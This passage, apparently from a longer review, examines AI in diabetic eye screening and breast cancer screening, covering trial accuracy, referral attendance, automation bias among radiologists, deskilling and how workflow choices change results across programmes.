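The reviewers also suggest checking more than the usual random 10% of cleared episodes, at least temporarily. In the London data, EyeArt would have cleared about 104,000 episodes, including roughly 20 with pre-proliferative or proliferative retinopathy. A 10% check would mean grading more than 10,000 episodes and finding about two of those cases. Such a check could reveal a system that has failed badly, but it is far too small to detect a modest rise in dangerous misses.

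Cost is a further gap, since the reviewers found no UK economic evaluation published since 2020.

### Singapore's mixed model

Singapore's national programme screens 120,000 to 200,000 people with diabetes a year at 23 clinics. In 2020, researchers there modelled the cost per patient of three arrangements. Human grading cost $77, AI alone cost $66, and AI followed by human grading of suspicious or inconclusive results cost $62. The combined arrangement is probably cheapest because human graders can catch the AI's false alarms before patients are sent to a specialist.

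The AI, SELENA+, flagged 23% of cases, so the other 77% would need no human grader. MONA's result in London was similar, but it missed many cases of maculopathy, so the 77% figure means little without the sensitivity at the same threshold. In 2025, ADA Meeting News reported that people still graded everything in Singapore and that the programme planned to switch. Retinal Physician now describes SELENA+ as deployed nationally.

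### AI as the only reader

The United States went further in 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to examine adults with diabetes without a clinician reading the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks their quality and flags any that need retaking. Within a minute it reports that disease is present and the patient should see a specialist, that disease is absent and the patient should return in 12 months, or that the photographs are not good enough.

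In the trial that led to its authorisation, IDx-DR flagged 87% of adults with referable disease and cleared 91% of those without it. These figures are not directly comparable with the London ones, because the American threshold is lower. On the standard research scale, IDx-DR is designed to refer people from level 35 upwards, while English graders count levels 20 to 35 as background retinopathy. Someone at level 35 with no maculopathy would be referred to a specialist in the United States but invited back for routine screening in England. Two more systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, are now authorised in the United States, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*.

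A later trial, reported in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested AI as the sole reader in ordinary Australian clinics. It enrolled 863 people at five general practices and diabetes clinics between August 2021 and June 2023. Participants photographed their own eyes in the waiting room with an automated camera, then took a printout with a link to the result into their appointment. Human graders later checked the images.

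The AI's sensitivity was 83.7% (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 88.3%) and its specificity 96.1%. The Centre for Eye Research Australia's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial* leads with the overall accuracy of 93.3%, which is a poor guide. The three figures imply that about 23% of cases had referable disease, so software that cleared everyone would have been 77% accurate. Sensitivity is more important because it shows that the AI missed about one in six cases of referable disease, and no person would have caught them if the AI had been working alone. The institute lists fewer false negatives among the improvements it wants.

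### Photographs that nobody can grade

Poor photographs are the most common practical problem. In the Australian trial, the AI could not grade 13.4% of cases. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an earlier Australian study from 2018 and 2019, excluded 14% of its 236 participants for missing or unusable images. Small pupils accounted for 21 of the 33 exclusions and cataracts for seven. The study's sensitivity of 96.9% covers only participants with usable photographs.

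Rates elsewhere are much higher. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists 29% and 35% for two American studies of adults and 58% for a study in Thailand. None of the three studies used drops at first, though the Thai clinics began to after three months. All three counted ungradable photographs as a reason for referral, at least in part of their workflow. Referring these patients is the safe choice, but it can fill eye clinics with people whose only problem was a small pupil, and it cancels much of the benefit of having an AI decide.

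A low ungradable rate is not necessarily better, however. The Australian AI rejected fewer images than human graders did (13.4% against 15.6%), which could mean that it reads poor photographs well or that it accepts photographs it should reject. The London data suggest that some systems accept photographs they should reject. Human graders in London judged about 5,600 episodes ungradable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 95% of these for a person to look at, and MONA only a little over a third. With MONA as a filter, about 3,500 people would have been told they had no disease on the basis of photographs that trained graders judged ungradable. The problem mostly affects older people. When ungradable cases count as ones the AI should flag, MONA's sensitivity is 75% overall and 59% in people aged 75 or over.

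### What an immediate result does to patients

Finding the disease helps only if the patient then sees a specialist, and many don't. An AI in the clinic can give its result while the patient is still there. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies to see whether this leads more patients to attend their follow-up appointment.

| Study | What the comparison group received | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group |
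|---|---|---|---|
| United States, young people (ACCESS) | Advice to see an eye specialist, with no photograph | 64% | 22% |
| United States, adults in primary care | Routine referral in earlier years, with no photograph | 55% | 19% |
| United States, adults | Photographs that people graded remotely | 36% | 12% |
| China | Photographs that people graded | 78% | 58% |
| Rwanda | The same AI screening, with the result 3 to 5 days later | 52% | 40% |
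| Thailand | Photographs that nurses graded | 89% | 71% or 77% |

Leigh and colleagues give both Thai comparison figures in different places, and the smaller gap is not statistically significant. Overall, people in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), a difference of 24 percentage points. This amounts to one extra completed referral for every four patients referred, not every four screened as Leigh and colleagues describe it, because the figures count only patients who were due a follow-up appointment. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, because the results vary widely and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished. It is also hard to attribute the whole effect to the AI, because several studies also changed other things. For example, the adults in American primary care got a phone call to book their appointment,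 and the Thai patients got text reminders.

The two largest effects come from studies that compared unlike groups. ACCESS randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a Baltimore diabetes centre to an AI eye examination during their visit or to a referral with scripted advice. All 81 in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group within six months. This is a real gain in screening, but it follows almost automatically from doing the test on the spot. The 64% rate for attending follow-up is not comparable with the 22%, because it covers only 25 young people who had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone referred, most of whom had no particular reason to worry. None of the 18 people in the comparison group who saw a specialist had the disease.

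The AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79% when checked against a specialist's review of the ACCESS photographs. It flagged 25 of 81 people, so these figures imply 10 correct referrals and 15 false alarms. The AI therefore got more people to a specialist partly by referring some who didn't need to go, which would matter more in a place with few specialists.

The Rwandan trial is the cleanest test of whether people are more likely to attend a referral if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that AI screening of 827 people found 275 who needed a referral. The researchers randomly assigned these people to hear at once or after human graders had read the images three to five days later. Those who heard at once left with a colour-coded report, and the others got a text message and a phone call.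 Attendance was 51.5% in the immediate group, so nearly half still didn't go, and 39.6% in the delayed group. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). If the effect is real, one more person attends for every eight or so who get their result immediately. A human grader working in the clinic could presumably do the same, as Leigh and colleagues point out, but few clinics can afford one.

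It is less clear whether these gains reach the patients who most need them. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics, some referred by their doctor and others by an AI. AI screening was associated with more African-American patients going on to see an eye specialist (p = 0.02). These patients have traditionally been less likely to have annual eye examinations and more likely to arrive with severe disease. The researchers adjusted for social and clinical differences, but call the analysis exploratory. A randomised trial in San Diego's community clinics should provide stronger evidence, but its researchers seem to have published only the protocol so far. The protocol, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, reports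 that fewer than a third of such clinics in the United States offer eye care on site.

Higher attendance can outweigh lower accuracy. Suppose 100 people with treatable disease visit a diabetes clinic. If an AI screens all of them and detects disease in 84%, and 64% of those then see a specialist as advised, 54 are seen. If the clinic refers everyone to a specialist who never makes a mistake, but only 22% go, 22 are seen. These percentages come from different trials, so the example is only illustrative. In a programme like England's, where most people already attend, using AI as the sole reader can raise attendance much less, and its misses matter more.

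### A filter after a positive screen

AI can also reduce the false alarms that screening creates. Photographs are a poor test for macular oedema, the swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight in maculopathy. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to build a cross-sectional scan of the retina, directly shows the fluid that causes the swelling.

*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Hong Kong that randomly assigned 276 people whose screening photographs suggested macular oedema to two groups. Everyone in the comparison group was referred, as usual. In the other group, an AI read an OCT scan first, and if it marked the scan as uncertain, an ophthalmologist decided whether to refer the person.

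| | Usual referral | AI reads an OCT scan first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 139 | 137 |
| Referred | 139 | 54 |
| Had macular oedema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without macular oedema | 96 (69% of referrals) | 13 (24% of referrals) |

The counts come from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), whose researchers developed the system. The AI marked 39 people as having oedema and 17 as uncertain. Referrals fell by 60%, and every person with oedema was among those referred. Specialists examined everyone, including the people the AI pathway would not have referred, so this is a much better check for missed cases than most screening studies provide.

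The evidence on safety is thin because it rests on 41 cases. The published confidence interval for sensitivity, 100% to 100%, is an artefact of the method. A standard calculation gives 91% to 100%, so the system could miss up to about one case in 11. An earlier phase of the study, in which the AI's results did not affect care, found a sensitivity of 98.8%. The reduction in needless referrals is far more certain. These false-positive referrals fell by 45 points, so the 20-point non-inferiority margin hardly matters.

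### Why AI could decide alone here first

American clinics were using AI as the only reader of retinal photographs years before Spanish researchers tested leaving mammograms unread by humans. Several features of eye screening made it easier to rely on AI alone.

The best explanation is probably what the AI replaces. In European breast screening it would replace one or both of two trained readers. In an American primary care clinic it often replaces no examination at all, so even a sole reader that misses one case in six may find more disease than the present arrangement does. England fits this explanation, because graders there already look at everyone's photographs. Its advisers haven't yet recommended AI even as a filter, although they have seen evidence on some of the same products.

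Evidence is also much easier to gather. The Spanish trial needed 31,301 women to find 252 cancers. If 12% of people with diabetes have sight-threatening disease, about 2,000 participants would supply as many cases. Researchers can also check an AI's results straight away by having experts grade the same photographs, instead of waiting years for interval cancers. But this check counts only disease visible in a photograph, which is a serious weakness for macular oedema.

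Mistakes are usually less harmful too. A false alarm leads to an eye examination rather than a biopsy. Retinopathy tends to worsen slowly, so someone whose early case is missed should have another chance to be diagnosed in a year or two.

That last argument is weakest for the people a sole reader is meant to help, because a second chance depends on coming back. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* cites a Danish registry study in which 26.6% of people had no recorded eye screening in six years. If the AI wrongly clears a photograph taken when such a person visits for something else, the next photograph may come too late to save their sight.

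## How readers change when AI joins the pathway

Unless an AI reads alone, its effect on screening depends partly on how people respond to it. Trials measure the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, so they cannot show whether a radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had missed it too. To study this, researchers ask radiologists to read the same images with and without AI, or give them AI advice that is sometimes wrong. These experiments are small, and in most of them about half the women have cancer.

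### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in breast imaging. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and saw a suggested grade with each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

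| Radiologists | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect is a poor guide to practice, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a wrong grade doesn't always change the decision to recall. The two columns also cover different mammograms, so those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

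Later experiments have used real products and the mistakes they made. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's AI. The researchers chose a set in which the AI missed 14 cancers and marked 14 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) when reading alone to 39% (five or six) with the AI. But on the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though the marks were wrong. One case described by AuntMinnie suggests why. The AI had put three marks on a normal mammogram, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading alone, but only two did with the AI, probably because a score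 of 35 reassured them.

Both changes could also have happened because the readers were less inclined to recall anyone the second time. They all read without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having done the test before.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI marks on brain scans affected nine readers across 20 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. So experience seems to protect readers against false marks but not against missing ones. Readers can check a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompts them to check a spot the AI missed.

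Taib's team concluded that vendors should set thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the London arbitrators seemed more likely to dismiss a correct mark when wrong ones surrounded it.

### Delaying the advice or explaining it

One possible remedy is to require radiologists to examine the mammograms before they see the AI's assessment. The Copenhagen programme instructs them to do this, according to *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Netherlands that includes two experiments on AI support.

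In one of these, nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times, once without AI, once with the AI's marks shown immediately, and once with the marks hidden until they clicked a button. Gommers deliberately included 48 mammograms on which the AI did badly. The figures below are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
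| AI did well (102 mammograms) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AI did badly (48 mammograms) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The radiologists did worse than chance on the 48 difficult mammograms even without AI, because images that mislead an AI often mislead people too, and they did worse still with it. The published percentages imply that only nine of the 48 women had cancer, so the nine radiologists had 81 chances between them to find one. They found 22 without AI, 16 with marks on request and ten with marks shown at once. Showing marks only on request may be slightly better than showing them at once, but the differences are not statistically significant. The study was also a weak test of having radiologists look before seeing the AI's opinion, because they always saw its overall risk category as soon as they opened the case.

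Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led a more direct test. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and in 34% when they saw it after forming their own opinion. Forming an opinion first made almost no difference. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still calls it the easiest protection available, which seems too optimistic given his own results.

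Showing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI worked better, cutting both rates to about 17%. An adjusted analysis implies a smaller fall, to around 24%. The heatmaps may not explain the whole fall, because the radiologists always had them in their last session, so practice may have helped. Also, if the heatmaps came from the unaltered AI, they may have contradicted the altered grades, giving the readers a clue that a genuinely mistaken AI would not provide.

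Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, explaining the system's reasoning and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. Gommers proposed hiding the AI's output when it is uncertain. In a related Dutch project, Sarah Verboom and colleagues developed a measure of certainty. When the AI decided only the cases it was certain about and two radiologists read the rest, readings fell by nearly 40%, with similar detection and recall rates. Nobody seems to have tested whether hiding uncertain outputs also reduces automation bias.

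### When the AI reads first

In those experiments the AI advised the person making the first reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an AI's first reading. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the first reader was randomly chosen to be either an AI made by the French company Hera-MI or one of five other radiologists. A second random draw decided whether the second reader was told which it was. All the first readers' marks looked the same. The second readers could accept, remove or add marks, and there was no arbitration afterwards.

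| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but not enough to make up for its lower specificity. They improved sensitivity much less after the AI than after a colleague, because they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a colleague had marked. Without those dismissals, final sensitivity after an AI first reading would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist's.

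After adjusting for whether the first opinion was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. They interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI. A simpler explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, since the analysis did not adjust for how obvious a mistake was. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses, and some of the AI's marks surrounded tissue in which reviewers could see nothing unusual.

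Knowing who had read first also seemed to help. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). The cases in which they knew include some first read by a colleague as well as some first read by an AI, so the comparison does not show whether people check machines more carefully than colleagues. The abstract nevertheless attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI.

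The absolute figures do not carry over to live screening, because the radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare and were reading a set with an unusually high proportion of cancers. Even with radiologists reading first, the results imply that a programme would recall 17% of women, several times the usual European rate.

### Reading a list full of cancers

The proportion of cancers in a set of images itself changes how people read them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used stored Swedish mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading and consensus discussions, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's AI. They were not told how many of the women had cancer.

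| | Women flagged | Sensitivity after consensus | Specificity after consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 34% | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 59% | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 46% | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, no consensus | 36% | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original readers had, but would have recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold. That is probably part of the explanation, but the radiologists also had no earlier images and knew that their decisions would not affect any patient.

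It is sensible for radiologists to adjust their recall threshold somewhat to the AI score. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without. In ordinary screening, with six cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with this shadow has about an 11% chance of cancer. Among the women with the highest AI score in MASAI, where radiologists found 72 cancers per 1,000, the chance would be about 61%. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, it would be about 0.4%. A radiologist who ignored the score would recall too few women in the first group and too many in the second.

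The AI has already analysed the shadow, which may be why the woman has a high score. A radiologist who becomes more suspicious because of the score, and then again because of the shadow, may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. This would produce extra false positives, and may partly explain why radiologists in the Spanish AITIC trial recalled more of the high-scored women when they knew the scores.

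Triage also leaves a list on which almost nobody has cancer. According to Gommers, MASAI used separate worklists for single and double reading, and only experienced radiologists read the single-reading list. Gommers quotes the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans on the danger of such a list: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it". There is some sign of this in ordinary screening. In a Norwegian study, detection fell from 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth image in a batch to 3.7 at the 150th, and false positives and reading times fell too. Readers may come to expect normal images after a long run of them, though tiredness could also contribute. England's CO-OPS trial, which used much shorter batches, found no overall gain in detection when the second reader went through the batch in reverse order.

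When the Swedish radiologists used the AI, they moved back towards its threshold, which the researchers had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in normal screening. They changed their opinion from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only six times. About a third of the 168 changes were wrong, because the woman had cancer. Most of them involved findings to which the reader had given the lowest suspicious grade, and readers seldom dropped a finding they felt sure about. After consensus, using the AI had spared 71 healthy women a recall but led to 23 more missed cancers. It also cut the average time for a double reading from 21 seconds to 13.

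As in Taib's experiment, the readers always had the AI in the second session. But their shift towards the AI's threshold is large, which suggests that choosing an AI's threshold also partly sets the threshold of the people who work with it.

### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can help show why a reader missed a cancer. In her other experiment, Gommers tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first alone and then at least seven weeks later with the AI system Transpara. The area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and every radiologist improved. Transpara alone scored 0.99.

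With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed, but they spent about five seconds less on images the AI rated low risk and about ten seconds more on those it rated medium-high. The counts below group the missed cancers by cause, based on the eye-tracking data, and are calculated from the published percentages.

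| What happened | Misses without AI | Misses with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the cancer | 21 | 10 |
| Looked for a second or less | 50 | 24 |
| Looked for longer and did not recall | 94 | 81 |
| All | 165 | 115 |

The AI roughly halved the number of cancers that radiologists missed because they overlooked them or barely glanced at them, but it made much less difference to those they looked at properly and judged harmless. This change in the mix of the two kinds of miss is not statistically significant, but it fits the London study, in which arbitrators dismissed most of the early cancers that the AI had flagged.

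The narrower search did little harm in this experiment because the AI put none of the cancers in its lowest risk category. The risk was visible in a few cases where the AI was less certain. For example, eight of the 12 radiologists recalled a 50-year-old woman with cancer when reading alone, but only four did so with help from the AI, which rated her mammogram as intermediate.

Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes and found that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Pesapane cites this as the mechanism behind the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%, but a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems much too small to explain it. Readers probably saw most of the additional cancers they missed but judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them.

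### Loss of skill

People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma (a common type of precancerous growth) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

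The study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things besides the AI changed over those months. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a very short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark something, which they could perhaps unlearn quickly.

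*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills as scarce. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then compare how well both groups perform without it.

There is little direct evidence that readers in breast screening lose skill by using AI, but the question matters for both practice and training. If AI halves the number of human readings, a programme must either have fewer readers or accept that each gets less practice. In an editorial on Taib's study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care with residents, who may never learn to read without help.

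### What happened with the earlier computer aids

American clinics began adopting the older computer-aided detection software in the late 1990s. It marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and insurers paid extra for its use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without it in routine American practice and found little or no benefit. Fenton and colleagues also found more false alarms with the software. But the British CADET II trial, published in 2008, found that one reader using the software detected about as many cancers as two readers and recalled slightly more women.

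The difference in comparison groups does not explain this. The American studies compared a radiologist using the software with a radiologist working alone, while CADET II compared one with two radiologists, which should have been harder to match. More likely explanations are these:

- In CADET II the same women's mammograms went through both kinds of reading, whereas the American studies compared different women and partly different clinics, so some real benefit may have been hidden.
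- The British readers were trial participants with training in the software and a large annual caseload. In the United States, clinics bought the software and used it as they liked.
- American radiologists already recall about 10% of women, according to Gommers, so they may have been more likely to act on the software's many false marks.
- Some American radiologists may have relied on the marks instead of searching for themselves. Pesapane's team suspects that this kind of bias contributed more to the software's failure than people realised. Earlier eye-tracking research cited by Gommers also found that people using computer marks searched less of the image.

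A careful trial of the older software with trained readers did not predict what happened in ordinary clinics, and MASAI, a trial of today's AI, could have had the same weakness. But radiologists in Germany and Denmark have since used AI in routine practice and found more cancers. The American studies of the older software did not show such an increase, so today's AI looks unlikely to simply repeat that history.

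### What shows up in live screening

Some laboratory effects have been weaker in live programmes, and others have hardly been studied outside the laboratory. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) also describes direct evidence on many of these biases in breast imaging as limited.

| Effect | In experiments | In live programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cancers the AI did not mark | Large | Likely but small: readers in Córdoba and Germany found fewer cancers in low-risk images when they knew the AI's rating |
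| Acting on false marks | Mostly inexperienced readers | Recalls rose in Córdoba but not in MASAI or Copenhagen |
| Dismissing the AI's correct marks | Clear | Stockholm's radiologists dismissed most AI-only flags, but nobody yet knows how many were cancers |
| Recalling more when cancer is common | Large | Consistent with AITIC, where readers also saw the AI's marks |
| Searching less of the image | Small | Not measured |
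| Losing unaided skill | Not tested in mammography | One disputed study, in colonoscopy |

Even a large laboratory effect may be hard to see in a live programme, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose radiologists reading alone would find seven cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI leaves one in ten of these unmarked. If the missing mark reduced radiologists' sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, the programme would find about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. MASAI and the German and Danish programmes each found at least one more cancer per 1,000 with AI, a gain that is net of any such losses.

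The loss would be much larger if the AI got worse without anyone noticing. If a software update or a new X-ray machine caused it to miss a third of the cancers instead of a tenth, the loss from the same fall in sensitivity would be about 0.7 per 1,000, which is most of the gain. In the editorial, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Clauser warned that radiologists used to an accurate system might not notice such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

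## Why the same AI gives different results in different places

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows how much results depend on the way a programme uses its AI, by comparing 17 workflows on the same women. The study, called GEMINI, took place in Aberdeen and covered 10,889 women who attended routine screening between February and October 2023. The AI was Mia, made by the London company Kheiron. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but NHS and university staff did the analysis in a workspace that the company could not enter.

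### An extra read in live screening

Two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again with the AI's outlines in view. The senior readers did this for 1,345 women (12.4%), recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that the usual reading found.

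Each extra cancer found came with four false positives and 122 extra reviews, but the senior readers settled 63% of those reviews within 30 seconds. They made more than half of their dismissals because the area looked the same on an earlier mammogram, which the AI had no access to. They found three of the 11 cancers in the quick reviews, so they were not dismissing the AI's flags automatically.

The AI may not be the only reason the 11 cancers were found. Four of the women had already been through arbitration, so at least one person had been suspicious before the AI flagged them. The senior readers were also told to recall women with subtle changes, which may be a lower threshold than arbitrators usually apply. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women they dismissed have cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not finished.

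The Stockholm study and the German third-reader study also tested AI as an extra reader, with different products. The table is calculated from the three studies' counts.

| | Stockholm | Germany | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged only by the AI | 3.4% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Share of these women recalled | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| Cancers per 100 of these recalls | 22 | 7 | 20 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women screened | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

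Sites where the AI flagged more women found more extra cancers, though three sites are too few to show that one caused the other. The number of extra recalls depended more on the people reviewing the flags, who recalled women far more readily in Germany than at the other two sites.

### Sixteen more workflows for the same women

For the other workflows, the researchers used the recorded opinions to work out what would have happened under different rules. Under one rule, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. Under a more cautious rule, it does so only when both classify the mammogram as normal, so a second person still checks every proposed recall. The researchers combined these rules with the extra read and tried four AI thresholds, from 1 (fewest flags) to 4 (most).

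| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings, including arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra read, threshold 2 (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra read, threshold 1 | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces second reader on agreed normals, threshold 3 | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces second reader on all agreements, threshold 1 | One cancer fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Main workflow: agreed normals (threshold 3) plus extra read (threshold 2) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
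| Three similar combinations at other thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |
| Six remaining combinations | +6.6% to +10.4% | +2.7% to +12.0% | −19% to −40% |

With the same women, readers and AI, the change in recalls ranges from a 12% fall to a 12% rise depending on the workflow. The main workflow shows why. Dropping the second reader when the first reader and the AI agreed that a woman's result was normal would have spared about 59 healthy women a recall. The extra read then added 55 recalls, including the 11 women with cancer. The total hardly changed, but more of the recalled women had cancer.

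The researchers report that the main workflow was superior to ordinary double reading for cancer detection, but this result was close to guaranteed. An extra read can only add cancers, so the workflow could do worse only if the AI missed cancers that only the second reader would have caught. The AI missed none of these, but there were probably few of them. If second readers in Aberdeen found the same share of cancers as in the Dutch study of double reading, only about a dozen of the 106 cancers depended on them.

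The 31% saving is also a best case, because it assumes that one person does each extra review. In the live study, two or three people did. The saving would be 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three.

### Fewer recalls in simulated triage, more in Córdoba

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens, all published by January 2024. The table shows their results by placement. A ratio of 1 means no difference from reading without AI.

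| Placement | Studies | Cancers found, ratio (95% confidence interval) | Recalls, ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Independent reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| AI marks shown to readers | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

The bottom row averages studies that point in different directions, so it can seem that AI changes nothing. The rise in recalls with independent readers comes largely from one simulation in Munich, where the ratio was 1.9. That study left out consensus discussion and counted every flag as a recall. In the other five studies, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 25% rise.

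Sossavi and colleagues conclude that triage lowers recalls, but recalls rose by 15% in the Spanish AITIC trial, which also used triage. Both findings can hold because four of the five triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled were simulations. In these, the AI cleared some mammograms and the researchers deleted any recalls that human readers had made among them. For the remaining mammograms, they reused the readers' original opinions, formed without AI. Two of the simulations also automatically recalled the women with the highest scores, but this added fewer recalls than the deletions removed. Recalls fell by 8% to 22% in the four simulations and rose by 5% in MASAI, the only live trial in the group.

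A simulation of AITIC would have reused the standard readers' opinions on the women the AI did not clear, and would have shown a 6% fall in detection and a fall in recalls. In the live trial in Córdoba, radiologists read those women's mammograms with the AI's marks in view, and detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. The simulations measure the effect of people no longer reading some mammograms, but they leave out any change in how people read the rest, which had a larger effect in this trial.

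The meta-analysis's table lists a 21% fall in consensus discussions in Stockholm when AI replaced one radiologist, but the trial's own counts show a 21% rise. The corrected figure strengthens the general conclusion of Sossavi and colleagues that an AI second reader moves some of the work from reading to arbitration.

### Combining two readers who both make mistakes

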